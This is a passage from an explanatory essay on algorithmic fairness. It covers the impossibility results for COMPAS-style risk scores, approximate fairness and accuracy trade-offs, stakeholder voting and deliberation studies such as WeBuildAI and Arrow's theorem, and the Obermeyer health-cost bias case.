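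A group's false positive rate equals p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR), where p is the group's base rate, PPV is the positive predictive value and FNR is the false negative rate. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must therefore differ.

Suppose the tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the group with a base rate of 50%, it correctly flags 300 of the 500 people who will reoffend. A PPV of 0.6 means that it also wrongly flags 200 of the 500 who will not, so the false positive rate is 40%. In the group with a base rate of 30%, it correctly flags 180 of the 300 people who will reoffend and wrongly flags 120 of the other 700, so the false positive rate is 17%.

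Under the equation, a tool that catches anyone can satisfy the rival definitions at the same time only if the groups have equal base rates or every flag is right. If every flag is right, both false positive rates are zero.

Chouldechova considered which equality to give up for COMPAS. If the court keeps PPV equal and lowers the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants, the false negative rate for Black defendants has to rise from 28% to about 70%. The tool would then miss most of the Black defendants who go on to reoffend. The court could instead keep PPV and the false negative rate equal and accept unequal false positive rates. Chouldechova thought it might be better, at least in some cases, to give up equal PPV by setting a different cut-off for each group.

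ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, from later in 2016, describes a test on the Broward data that made the rates of both kinds of error equal for Black and white defendants. Flags were then right 69% of the time for Black defendants, up from 63%, and still 59% of the time for white defendants. A flag would then mean something different depending on the defendant's race, and separate cut-offs could meet the same legal objection as in *Ricci v. DeStefano*.

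The article also reports that four research groups had independently found the same conflict, and that Broward County had not changed how it used the scores. Its headline is slightly overstated, because the gap in false positive rates was inevitable only if the flags had to be right equally often for both groups and the tool could not be allowed to miss far more Black reoffenders.

### The theorem for scores

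Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give probabilities. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: scores match the actual rates of reoffending in each group.
- Balance for the positive class: people who reoffend have the same average score in each group.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in each group.

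The two balance conditions adapt error-rate balance to scores. Kleinberg and his co-authors proved that a method can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

The proof is short. If ten people score 30% and the scores are calibrated, three of the ten will reoffend, which is also what their scores add up to. The same holds for every other score, so a group's average score equals its base rate p. Let x be the average score of people who do not reoffend and y the average score of people who do. Then (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to

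x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y).

The balance conditions require people who reoffend to have the same average score in both groups, and likewise people who don't. Calibration requires each group's average score to equal its base rate. If the base rates are 50% and 30%, these conditions can all hold only if everyone who reoffends scores 100% and everyone else scores 0%, which is perfect prediction. If people who reoffend average 70% in both groups instead, people who don't must average 30% in the group with the higher base rate and 13% in the other.

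The exceptions, perfect prediction and equal base rates, are little practical help. Nobody can predict human behaviour perfectly. When base rates are equal, the method certain to meet all three conditions is to give everybody the same score, which is useless for deciding between people. A more informative tool may or may not meet the conditions.

Accepting small violations does not remove the conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a method can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. As the permitted violations shrink towards zero, so does the permitted distance from one of these two exceptions.

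The proof doesn't depend on software. A judge who sorts defendants in her head into likely and unlikely reoffenders faces the same conflict, so a court that replaced COMPAS with her judgement would still have it. The conflict would be harder to see, because judges don't usually write down a probability for each defendant.

Statistical parity, the requirement of equal selection rates, has a similar problem. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) shows that when base rates differ, a tool can have both equal selection rates and equal error rates only if it selects at random. A group's selection rate is p × (1 − FNR) + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is the group's base rate, FNR is its false negative rate and FPR is its false positive rate. If two groups have the same error rates but different base rates, their selection rates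 differ unless 1 − FNR equals FPR, which means the tool selects people who have the property only as often as people who don't.

Bargh and his co-authors, who work at the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, give the example of an invented bank. A third of the 6,000 experienced workers in the example repay their mortgages on time, compared with a tenth of the 2,000 young workers. In both groups, the bank preselects 30% of those who would repay and 30% of those who wouldn't. This satisfies both definitions, but it is no better than choosing at random. They recommend checking base rates before relying on statistical parity.

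### Does fairness require all of these conditions?

The theorem creates a dilemma only if fairness requires all three conditions. Hedden (2021) argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that fairness doesn't require all three. He imagines people who each receive a coin at random and then go at random to one of two rooms. Each coin is weighted and labelled with its true chance of landing heads. A predictor uses the chance on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 50%. Nobody could predict better from the available information, and the predictor ignores the rooms.

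Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Base rate (heads) | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| False negative rate | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Heads predictions that are right | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

Even with equal base rates, the predictor meets only one of the eleven criteria that Hedden lists, calibration within groups. It fails the other ten, including error-rate balance, predictive parity and statistical parity, because Room A has more coins that are easy to predict. Hedden thinks this predictor is obviously fair, so he concludes that none of the ten can be a requirement of fairness, although failing one may be evidence that something is wrong.

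One counterexample is enough to show that a condition isn't always necessary, so Hedden's argument succeeds within its narrow scope. He asks only whether a predictor is unfair to individuals because of their group, and leaves aside what people do with the predictions. He also acknowledges that, unlike race, room membership has no history of oppression behind it and no influence on which coin a person holds. A reply, which its authors summarise for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, holds that his argument does not apply to most automated decision systems in use today, and that some of the criteria he rejects might be necessary for those systems.

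The difference matters for COMPAS because a defendant's arrest record depends partly on where the police patrol, and patrols may follow race, whereas the room had nothing to do with the coin. Chouldechova found that among people who did not reoffend, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.72 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge. This disparity doesn't prove the score was unfair, but an investigator shouldn't dismiss it because of the coin example.

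Calibration is also a weak requirement, since a predictor can meet it by giving everyone in a group the same score. Hedden agrees that fairness may require more, such as ignoring group membership, but notes that this can conflict with calibration too. Suppose the coins have no labels, and the predictor knows only that every coin in room A has a 10% chance of heads and every coin in room B a 30% chance. The predictor can then be calibrated only by scoring people according to their room. Hedden would be inclined to give up the rule against using group membership. Someone who objects to judging people by their group would give up calibration instead, so the two would again disagree about values.

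### Settling for nearly equal

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, accept the theorem but doubt that it matters much in practice. People who build and use these tools rarely need exact equality, they argue, and might accept a gap of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points, depending on the setting. Bell and colleagues found that even small tolerances allow many combinations of rates that come close to equality in positive predictive value, false positive rate and false negative rate at the same time. Experiments on five real datasets supported this.

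Chouldechova's equation shows how much it helps to let the groups differ slightly on each measure. In this example, the base rates are 50% and 40%, and the groups may differ by up to five percentage points on each measure. The table lists the group with the higher base rate first.

| | PPV | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV and FNR exactly equal | 60%, 60% | 40%, 40% | 40%, 27% |
| Five-point tolerance | 62.5%, 57.5% | 42.5%, 37.5% | 34.5%, 30.8% |

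Allowing two five-point differences reduces the gap in false positive rates from 13 points to less than four. The same tolerances help much less when base rates are 50% and 30%, leaving a gap of about 15 points. A developer can therefore use the base rates and chosen tolerances to check whether a combination of fairness definitions is arithmetically possible before training a model.

This is consistent with the approximate theorem, because base rates of 50% and 40% count as nearly equal under a five-point tolerance. Choosing the tolerance is a moral decision, even if it looks technical, because a five-point gap can affect many people. If each group has 100,000 people who would not reoffend, that gap means 5,000 more people are wrongly flagged in one group than in the other.

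Bell and colleagues also found that near-equality becomes easier when resources are scarce, for instance when a programme has only a few places. Some of that gain may come from measuring gaps in percentage points. Suppose a court can flag only a handful of people, and the tool misses 97% of reoffenders in each group while 60% of its flags are right. In the group of 1,000 with a base rate of 50%, it makes 15 right flags and 10 wrong ones, so its false positive rate is 2%. In the group with a base rate of 30%, it makes nine right flags and six wrong ones, a rate of 0.9%. The gap is about one point, which is well within most tolerances. But a developer who reports only that gap will miss that a person who would not reoffend is still 2.3 times as likely to be flagged in one group as in the other, the same ratio as 40% to 17%. When PPV and FNR are equal across groups, that ratio depends only on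 the base rates, however few people the court flags.

### How accuracy affects the total

A better predictor gives people less unfairness to argue over. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, derived an equation for yes-or-no outcomes that makes this exact:

imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × difference in group make-up.

Imbalance is how much the groups' average scores differ among people with the same outcome. Miscalibration is how much the groups' actual outcomes differ among people with the same score. Both are weighted sums, with the most weight where there are many people and both groups are well represented. Mean squared error measures inaccuracy as the average squared difference between the score and the actual outcome (1 or 0). The last term is one group's share of the people who have the outcome minus its share of the people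 who don't.

Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget". If two groups of 1,000 have base rates of 50% and 30%, the group with the higher rate contributes 500 of the 800 people who reoffend (62.5%) and 500 of the 1,200 who don't (41.7%), a difference of 0.208. With a mean squared error of 0.2, the budget is about 0.042, and halving the error halves the budget. The budget is zero only when prediction is perfect or base rates are equal, so the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues follows as a special case.

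A correction that makes the scores less accurate therefore increases the total, even if it reduces the kind of unfairness it was meant to fix. Elzayn and Goldin tested this on the COMPAS data. When they gave their models more information about defendants, accuracy rose and the total fell. When they applied standard fairness corrections, one kind of unfairness tended to fall while another rose, and the total grew.

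The equation assumes two groups and a score that is calibrated for the population as a whole, which may stop being true when the population changes. It also adds up net amounts, so a disadvantage to one group at one point can cancel an advantage to it at another. The word "budget" is misleading because the two kinds of unfairness aren't interchangeable. A man who spends a month in jail because of a wrong flag gains nothing from better calibration. Elzayn and Goldin state that the equation describes a constraint, not how anyone should divide the total. A correction that increases the total can still be worth making if it reduces the kind of unfairness that does more harm.

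The conflict can disappear when the outcome is a quantity. In an example from Elzayn and Goldin, outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model's only information is which half a person's outcome falls in, so it predicts 0.25 or 0.75. One group makes up 10% of the people in the lower half and 90% of those in the upper half, and within each half group membership is unrelated to the exact outcome. The groups' average outcomes are far apart, at 0.7 and 0.3, yet the predictions are calibrated and balanced. However, the groups differ only in how often their members fall in each half, and the model always identifies the half correctly. Elzayn and Goldin also prove that calibration and balance conflict again if a group's share rises or falls steadily with the outcome and the average prediction never changes faster than the outcome. Many real models may well meet both conditions.

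### Changing what a flag does

The theorem treats the base rates and the decision as fixed. In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022), Ben Green argues that this view is too narrow. He says researchers run into the impossibility because they analyse a single decision in isolation, such as whether to detain or release a defendant with a given score. He would first ask what social conditions make the groups' base rates differ, and why a high score should do a person so much harm. Reformers can work on both problems before asking whether an algorithm helps.

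Making a flag less harmful would narrow the difference in harm between groups, even if their false positive rates stayed unequal. Chouldechova gives a formula for this. If everyone with a flag gets the same extra penalty, the average difference in penalty between groups, among people who do not reoffend, is the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. The COMPAS gap was 21 percentage points, so if a flag meant 30 more days in jail, Black defendants who did not reoffend would spend about six more days there on average than white defendants who did not reoffend. If a flag meant a text message with the date of the next hearing, the false positive rates would be just as unequal, but hardly anyone would be worse off.

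Green's argument is persuasive for bail, where courts have alternatives to jail. It helps less when the stakes come from what people are competing for, such as a single job or a donated kidney. Judges also have to decide current cases before base rates can converge. Lowering the stakes reduces the harm from violating a fairness criterion, but the criteria still conflict.

In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty (2026) treat the stakes as something to design. The stakes are how much better a favourable decision is for a person than an unfavourable one. In their model, each person decides whether to comply with a rule, such as a requirement to declare income correctly. Compliance has a private cost, and the tool receives only a noisy signal of what the person did. People know how the tool works, so they comply when the cost is no more than the stakes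 multiplied by how much compliance raises their chance of a favourable decision. The base rate of compliance therefore depends on the tool.

This lets an institution create one of the theorem's exceptions. It first equalises error rates by randomising some decisions, then adjusts the stakes for each group until both groups comply at the same rate. Equal base rates and equal error rates together ensure predictive parity.

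But the groups may have to face different consequences for the same decision. In one of Penn and Patty's examples, half of group X would comply without an incentive but only 16% of group Y would, because compliance costs more throughout group Y. Rewarding only group Y for a favourable decision brings both groups to 50%. When compliance costs more throughout one group, giving both groups the same incentive can't produce equal base rates. In another example, the groups' costs overlap in a way that allows the same strong incentive to bring both to 84%. In a third, the same incentive produces equal rates only if the institution penalises compliance, which reduces both to 16%.

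The assumptions are demanding because people must know the rule and be able to respond to it, and the institution must know enough about each group's costs to set the stakes. The model may suit tax compliance or eligibility for benefits, but Penn and Patty say it doesn't fit past criminal history or medical diagnoses, which nobody can change in response to a rule. Some institutions already vary consequences in this way, for example by scaling fines to income, but scaling them to race would be much harder to defend and, in many settings, unlawful.

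### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem implies that when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, a single statistic cannot prove a tool fair or unfair. A critic can nearly always find an accurate statistic on which the tool treats one group worse, and its vendor can often find another on which it treats the groups equally.

Unequal base rates force a trade-off, but they do not excuse every gap a tool has. They did not force the particular trade-off Northpointe made with COMPAS. Suppose COMPAS had had its overall PPV (61%) and its overall false negative rate (37%) in both groups. By Chouldechova's equation, the false positive rates would have been about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. The gap in false positive rates would have been 16 points instead of 21, and the 20-point gap in false negative rates would have disappeared.

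The base rates depend on the accuracy of the records. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in how ProPublica assembled its data had inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake distorted PPV but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. More seriously, the data record arrests rather than offences. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so many people recorded as not reoffending may have done so. Suppose half of each group reoffends, but police catch 80% of the reoffenders in one group and 60% in the other. The recorded base rates will be 40% and 30%, and the definitions will conflict in the recorded data even though both groups reoffend at the same rate.

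The theorem concerns a few statistics about groups, so it doesn't prove that fairness is impossible. No short list of statistics covers everything people mean by fairness. For example, a defendant's right to see the evidence and answer it doesn't depend on base rates.

Designers still have to choose which errors matter most, as Amsterdam did when it designed a model to select welfare applications for investigation. The best guide is usually what happens to the people a model flags. A court that jails people who are flagged has good reason to put false positive rates first. A school that uses flags to offer tutoring should worry more about the struggling students it misses.

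## Can stakeholders settle on a definition by voting or discussion?

Designers could ask the people a system affects which errors matter most, then count their votes or let them talk until they agree. Countries set tax rates this way without proving that one rate is right. Researchers have tried both methods with automated systems, and one of the most thorough attempts at voting concerned surplus food.

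### Voting on who gets the food

412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food from donors such as grocery shops, and volunteers drive it to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Dispatchers picked each destination by hand, often choosing what was convenient, and 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. The staff wanted an algorithm that would distribute the food more fairly, but sending it where need is greatest could mean longer drives for volunteers.

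Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, asked staff, volunteers, donors and recipient organisations to settle this trade-off. Nobody voted on a definition of fairness. The researchers built a model of each person's judgement, and the models voted on each donation:

1. Each participant looked at 40 to 50 pairs of invented recipient organisations and chose which one should get a donation. The organisations differed in travel time, local poverty, weeks since the last donation and a few other factors.
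2. Software estimated how much weight the person gave each factor. Adding up the weighted factors gives every organisation a score, and the model predicts that the person will usually prefer the one with the higher score.
3. Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rule and then chose which model should represent them. Ten chose the one learned from their comparisons.
4. For each donation, every model ranks all the eligible organisations, and a Borda count combines the rankings. If there are m organisations, a first place earns m − 1 points, a second place m − 2, and a last place nothing. Staff have 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%.
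5. A dispatcher sees the twelve organisations with the most points and picks one.

According to *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (2019), comparisons are used because people often can't explain their idea of fairness but can recognise fair and unfair cases. On 50 new pairs, the learned models matched an average of 83% of each person's choices, against 78% for the written rules. For one volunteer, though, the learned model matched only 56%.

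The same person could also express different values under the two methods. One staff member wrote a rule that favoured poor areas, but her comparisons gave more weight to travel time. She chose the model based on her comparisons because she found it more realistic. If the researchers had asked only for a rule, her vote would have favoured poor areas instead.

Lee and colleagues then ran the voting system on the records of 1,760 donations from 2018 and compared its choices with what the dispatchers had done:

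| | Dispatchers | Voting system |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Share going to the half of organisations that got least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Gini index (0 is perfect equality, 100 means one organisation gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate of the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

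The food would have gone to more organisations and poorer areas, with shorter drives. It's less clear how much of this improvement came from voting. Choosing organisations at random gave an even lower Gini index, 32, and the researchers didn't test a rule written by one sensible expert. The dispatchers' choices were uneven partly because they remembered the organisations they had used recently, so almost any deliberate policy might have improved on them. The results also come from a simulation that included only some of the constraints dispatchers face.

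Participants' opinions of the algorithm and the nonprofit improved. They all said that involving several groups made both seem fairer and more trustworthy. But one volunteer trusted the nonprofit less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty, income and access to food. She still called the algorithm fair, because everyone had helped build it.

### Three voters and three definitions

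Stakeholders could also vote on the definitions directly. Suppose three people advise the benefits office from the earlier example, and they rank three definitions like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant | Error-rate balance | Predictive parity | Statistical parity |
| Caseworker | Predictive parity | Statistical parity | Error-rate balance |
| Campaigner | Statistical parity | Error-rate balance | Predictive parity |

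Two of the three advisers prefer error-rate balance to predictive parity, two prefer predictive parity to statistical parity, and two prefer statistical parity to error-rate balance, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. Whichever definition the office adopts, two advisers prefer the same alternative. If the chair holds a vote between two definitions and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so the chair can decide the result by choosing the order of the votes.

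The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that changing the voting rule can't remove every problem of this kind. He considered rules that turn voters' rankings of three or more options into a single, consistent group ranking, and set four conditions, which *(Im)possibility of Collective Intelligence* (2022) lists:

- The rule works whatever rankings the voters hold.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
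- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how voters rank those two.
- No single voter always gets their way.

Arrow's theorem states that no rule meets all four conditions. Majority voting fails the first, because some sets of rankings produce a circular result. The Borda count fails the third. Suppose three claimants rank error-rate balance first, predictive parity second and statistical parity last, while two caseworkers rank predictive parity first, statistical parity second and error-rate balance last. Predictive parity wins with 7 points to 6 for error-rate balance and 2 for statistical parity. If the chair now drops statistical parity, which nobody put first, error-rate balance wins by 3 points to 2, although no one has changed their mind. In the same way, closing a pantry that had no chance of getting a delivery could change where 412 Food Rescue's system sends that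 delivery.

*Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) compares Arrow's theorem to the conflicts between fairness definitions. In both cases, several reasonable conditions can't all hold. Voting can still work, because Arrow showed that every rule can fail for some set of rankings, and real voters may not hold those rankings. If most of them put the same definition first, majority voting will find it. Majority preferences also can't form a circle when the options lie on a single scale and everyone prefers options closer to their own position. The size of the gap to tolerate between groups fits these conditions well, so voting on tolerances is safer than voting on definitions. *Aggregating User Preferences while Ensuring Equity, Diversity, and Inclusion using Graph Summarization* (2026) takes the theorem as a reason to ask which properties a rule preserves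 instead of looking for a single best rule.

A vote between single definitions may also leave out what people want, because most people Luo and colleagues asked about loans chose different definitions for different characteristics.

### Adding up instead of ranking

Arrow's rules use only the order in which people rank the options. A rule can do more if it also knows how much they care. Kinney (2025), in *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*, applies a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi to someone who cares about several measures of fairness and accuracy. He assumes that if two uncertain prospects are equally good on each measure taken separately, they are equally good overall. It follows that the overall value must be a weighted sum:

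overall value = constant + w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + …

Each u is the value the person places on the result for one measure, and each w is that measure's weight. Kinney leaves the choice of weights to deliberation.

Discussing specific options can narrow a dispute. Suppose one tool is 70% accurate with a two-point gap in false positive rates, and another is 75% accurate with a ten-point gap. If w is the number of points of accuracy that a stakeholder would give up to close one point of the gap, the tools score 70 − 2w and 75 − 10w. Everyone whose w is above 0.625 prefers the first tool. Two people who set w at 0.7 and 3 can therefore agree to buy the first tool, even though their values differ a lot.

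The argument works better for one person's competing concerns than for competing people. Its critics point out that two lotteries can look equally good to everyone in advance even though only one risks leaving somebody very badly off. Kinney grants that this objection has force when adding up people's well-being, but replies that he is adding up measures, and a measure, unlike a person, can't be wronged by a low score. That's a fair reply, but a town choosing a benefits tool also has to satisfy claimants and caseworkers.

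### Who gets a vote

Before a vote can settle what is fair, someone has to decide who votes and how much each vote counts, and people can also disagree about whether that decision is fair. In the food-donation system, staff supplied three of the 23 models but had 46% of the votes. Each staff member had about 15% of the votes, while each recipient organisation had 3%. If each model had counted as one vote, the staff's share would have been 13%.

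These weights are averages of what the participants proposed, and all but one participant thought that influence should depend on people's roles. Nearly all gave staff the most weight, because staff run the service and know it best. Someone who thinks that need creates the stronger claim would have given more to the recipient organisations. Averaging the proposals also gave every participant an equal vote, although the participants then rejected equal votes for decisions about the deliveries.

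The people who eat the food had no vote. Lee and colleagues explain that these people generally know little about how the food reaches them, and that the nonprofit, for privacy reasons, had no contact details for them. Staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them instead. The researchers planned to include them later, but the weights might have been different if they had taken part from the start.

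Developers of language models face the same problem, usually with less discussion. In a common training method, raters see two answers and pick the better one, much as the food-donation participants picked between organisations. The developers then fit one model to everybody's choices and train the system to produce answers that score highly on it. Suppose 60% of raters prefer blunt answers and 40% prefer cautious ones. The pooled model will score blunt answers higher, so the system will tend to be blunt with everyone. The company decides whose preferences count when it chooses which raters to hire. Collecting more ratings from the same mixture of people would only measure the 60% more precisely. *(Im)possibility of Collective Intelligence* proves a version of Arrow's theorem for machine learning, and argues that neither more data nor larger models would be enough to escape it.

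### Talking instead of voting

*Stakeholder Participation in AI* (2021) treats adding up preferences and involving citizens in decisions as separate traditions. Discussion has an advantage over voting because people can change their minds or think of an option nobody had listed.

Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2024), in *EARN Fairness*, asked 18 people with no background in AI to choose a fairness measure for a model that rates loan applicants' credit. Each person first worked alone, ranking their three favourites from eight measures. They didn't agree on a measure or even on a type of measure, and no two set the same tolerances throughout. The researchers then formed three teams, mixing people with different preferences, and told each team to find a measure that all its members approved, with a Borda vote as a fallback if discussion failed. A unanimity rule protects minorities because each member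 has a veto, but it also puts pressure on the last holdout to give way. Participants in this study had little to lose by giving way, since nobody's own loan depended on the result.

In Gibin, Krasanakis and Grumodas (2025), *Negotiating AI fairness*, 48 stakeholders ranked four rates that a system could equalise between groups. For lending, they preferred equal true positive rates, which is the equal opportunity definition. For identity checks, their rankings of three of the rates were too close to separate. They ranked equal selection rates last for both uses. In workshops for the same project, people from groups at risk of discrimination asked for a human to make the final decision and be able to consider personal circumstances, which none of the four rates measures.

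Kiva, a US nonprofit, lets people lend small sums to borrowers around the world and uses software to recommend loans to lenders. For *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026), Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues held three workshops with nine Kiva employees from five departments. The employees worried that a clear photograph of a smiling borrower may attract money for reasons unrelated to need. They also disagreed about how far Kiva should steer lenders. One suggested rotating loans through the best positions on the site, as some farmers' markets rotate their stalls. Another asked how much Kiva should "play God" when it could give lenders good search filters and let them choose.

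Each group agreed on three indicators of fairness. The most popular were how many lenders Kiva converts into regular users, and how often loans get funded when they are close to their deadline or their target. But the groups couldn't combine their indicators into an overall judgment, because nobody could predict how improving one would affect the others. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues want a dashboard of figures that different departments can argue over productively, and they don't expect complete agreement, so they don't regard this as a failure. Kiva hasn't built the dashboard, so there is no evidence yet that the workshops changed what happens to borrowers.

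The popularity of lender conversion is a reason for caution, because no borrowers took part. The employees argued that returning lenders will fund more borrowers, but a borrower whose loan attracted no money might have proposed a different indicator.

In all these studies, the organisers had settled a good deal before anyone arrived:

| Study | Who took part | What they could decide | What was already fixed |
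|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Staff, volunteers, donors, recipient organisations | How much each factor and each group's vote should count | The list of factors, and the plan to use an algorithm |
| Luo and colleagues | 18 people without AI expertise | A fairness measure and how large a gap to tolerate | The model, its data and the three protected characteristics |
| Gibin and colleagues | 48 stakeholders | The order of four rates | The four rates |
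| Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues | Nine employees | Three indicators of fairness | Two scenarios, both about recommending loans |

Some of this is unavoidable, because people can't discuss everything in two hours. The list of factors for the food donations came from earlier interviews with stakeholders, so they had some influence on it. But none of the participants in these studies decided whether the system should exist.

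### Can participants say no?

Critics argue that participation often makes a decision look legitimate after the organisation has already made it. Gibin and colleagues borrow the term "participation washing" for this, and argue that negotiations tend to favour whoever has more power. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) makes a related case against systems that add up individual preferences, and cites the food-donation project as an example. Its own case study is school assignment, where families can use a form to rank schools but not to ask for a better one nearby.

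In the food-donation study, participants came to trust the algorithm and the nonprofit more before the system had allocated any real donations. The paper presents this as a success, but it also gives the critics some support. If taking part raises trust by itself, an organisation with a bad system could gain trust the same way, so participants' trust is weak evidence that a system is fair. Formal consultation can also fail to stop a project. Amsterdam's Participation Council opposed the city's welfare model, but the city went on to pilot it.

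Participation can still improve a system. 412 Food Rescue's staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but the volunteers' models showed that some gave equal weight to the recipient organisations' needs. One staff member began to question how heavily she had weighted travel time. The fall in the volunteer's trust is also evidence against the critics, because a process designed only to win approval is unlikely to have shown her how far the staff's priorities differed from hers.

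There is less evidence that a design process can stop a project. Curto and Comim (2023), in *Fairness*, propose a process in which the stakeholders' first task includes deciding whether the system is needed, and the developers drop it if the stakeholders decide it isn't. They had not yet tried this. Lee and colleagues mention that Boston wanted software to set school starting times in a way that reduced racial disparities. The developers had overlooked things that mattered to the community, and the city dropped the plan after people objected. Because public opposition stopped that project, it isn't evidence that a design process could have.

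An organisation that wants more than approval from participants can tell them at the start which decisions are open, including whether to cancel the system, and commit to following the result. It also has to reopen the agreement when the system or the people it affects change. Most organisations will find this uncomfortable, especially if they have already paid for the software.

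## How can a system satisfy a fairness formula and miss its purpose?

Even if the benefits office, its claimants and its critics agree on a formula, and the developers build a tool that meets it, the tool may still treat honest claimants no better than the old one did. One reason is that every formula depends on the records the office feeds into it. A health score widely used in the United States shows how much can go wrong with such records.

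### Predicting cost instead of illness

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex conditions extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so they use software to find the patients who would benefit most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the most widely used of these tools. They compared its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital with the patients' actual costs and health in the year the scores were supposed to predict. The hospital automatically identified patients scoring above the 97th percentile for its programme, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

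The tool did not use race. By one standard test it was also fair:

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The first two rows show a score that is close to calibrated within each group, so an auditor who checked only those rows would have passed it. But at the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

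The cause was the target variable, because the manufacturer had trained the tool to predict a patient's total medical spending. US health care spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones, by $1,801 a year among patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest reasons including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and how doctors treat Black patients. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understates how ill Black patients are, and making it more accurate would not fix this.

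To estimate the damage, the researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors' judgement had corrected little of this disparity. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled people at random among those with similar scores.

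Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models in the same way, changing only the target. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Target variable | Black share of the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
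| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer worked with the researchers on a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

One could argue that the formula was not at fault, because checking calibration against health would have exposed the problem immediately. On this view, developers need a better target but can keep their fairness definitions. I think this is mostly right about this tool, and the 84% figure is strong evidence for it.

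It still depends on having a second measure of health to check against, and that measure has gaps too. Doctors can only record conditions they have diagnosed, so patients who rarely see a doctor may be sicker than their files show. The programme was also meant to help the patients who would benefit most, and the developers assumed that these were the sickest.

### Whether a measure captures what it names

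Social scientists would describe the health score as lacking construct validity, which is the extent to which a measure captures the thing it is named after. Jacobs and Wallach divide the idea into seven aspects, and the health score does badly on at least three:

- Content validity: the measure should cover what matters about the construct and nothing else. Cost reflects a patient's access to care as well as her illness.
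- Discriminant validity: the measure should follow other characteristics only as far as the construct does. Only 18% of the patients selected were Black, although racial gaps in US health might lead one to expect the opposite pattern.
- Predictive validity: the measure should predict related facts that the developers left out of it. Patients with equal scores did not have equal health.

All three checks need information from outside the tool, and a fairness formula computed on cost data doesn't supply it. Agreement with another tool can be misleading. Jacobs and Wallach note that COMPAS scores would probably match those of other tools that also treat arrests as crimes, because they share the same flaw.

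A measure should also be reliable, meaning that it gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed. The UK's Universal Credit system measured claimants' income over one-month periods set by the date they applied. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could have both payments counted in one period, appear to earn £2,000 a month, and lose benefit. Jacobs and Wallach point out that the developers might have caught this error by checking whether claimants' measured income depended on when they applied. Comparing groups might not have revealed it, because it could affect every group equally. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same framework to language models used as judges.

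### Corrections that hide the bias

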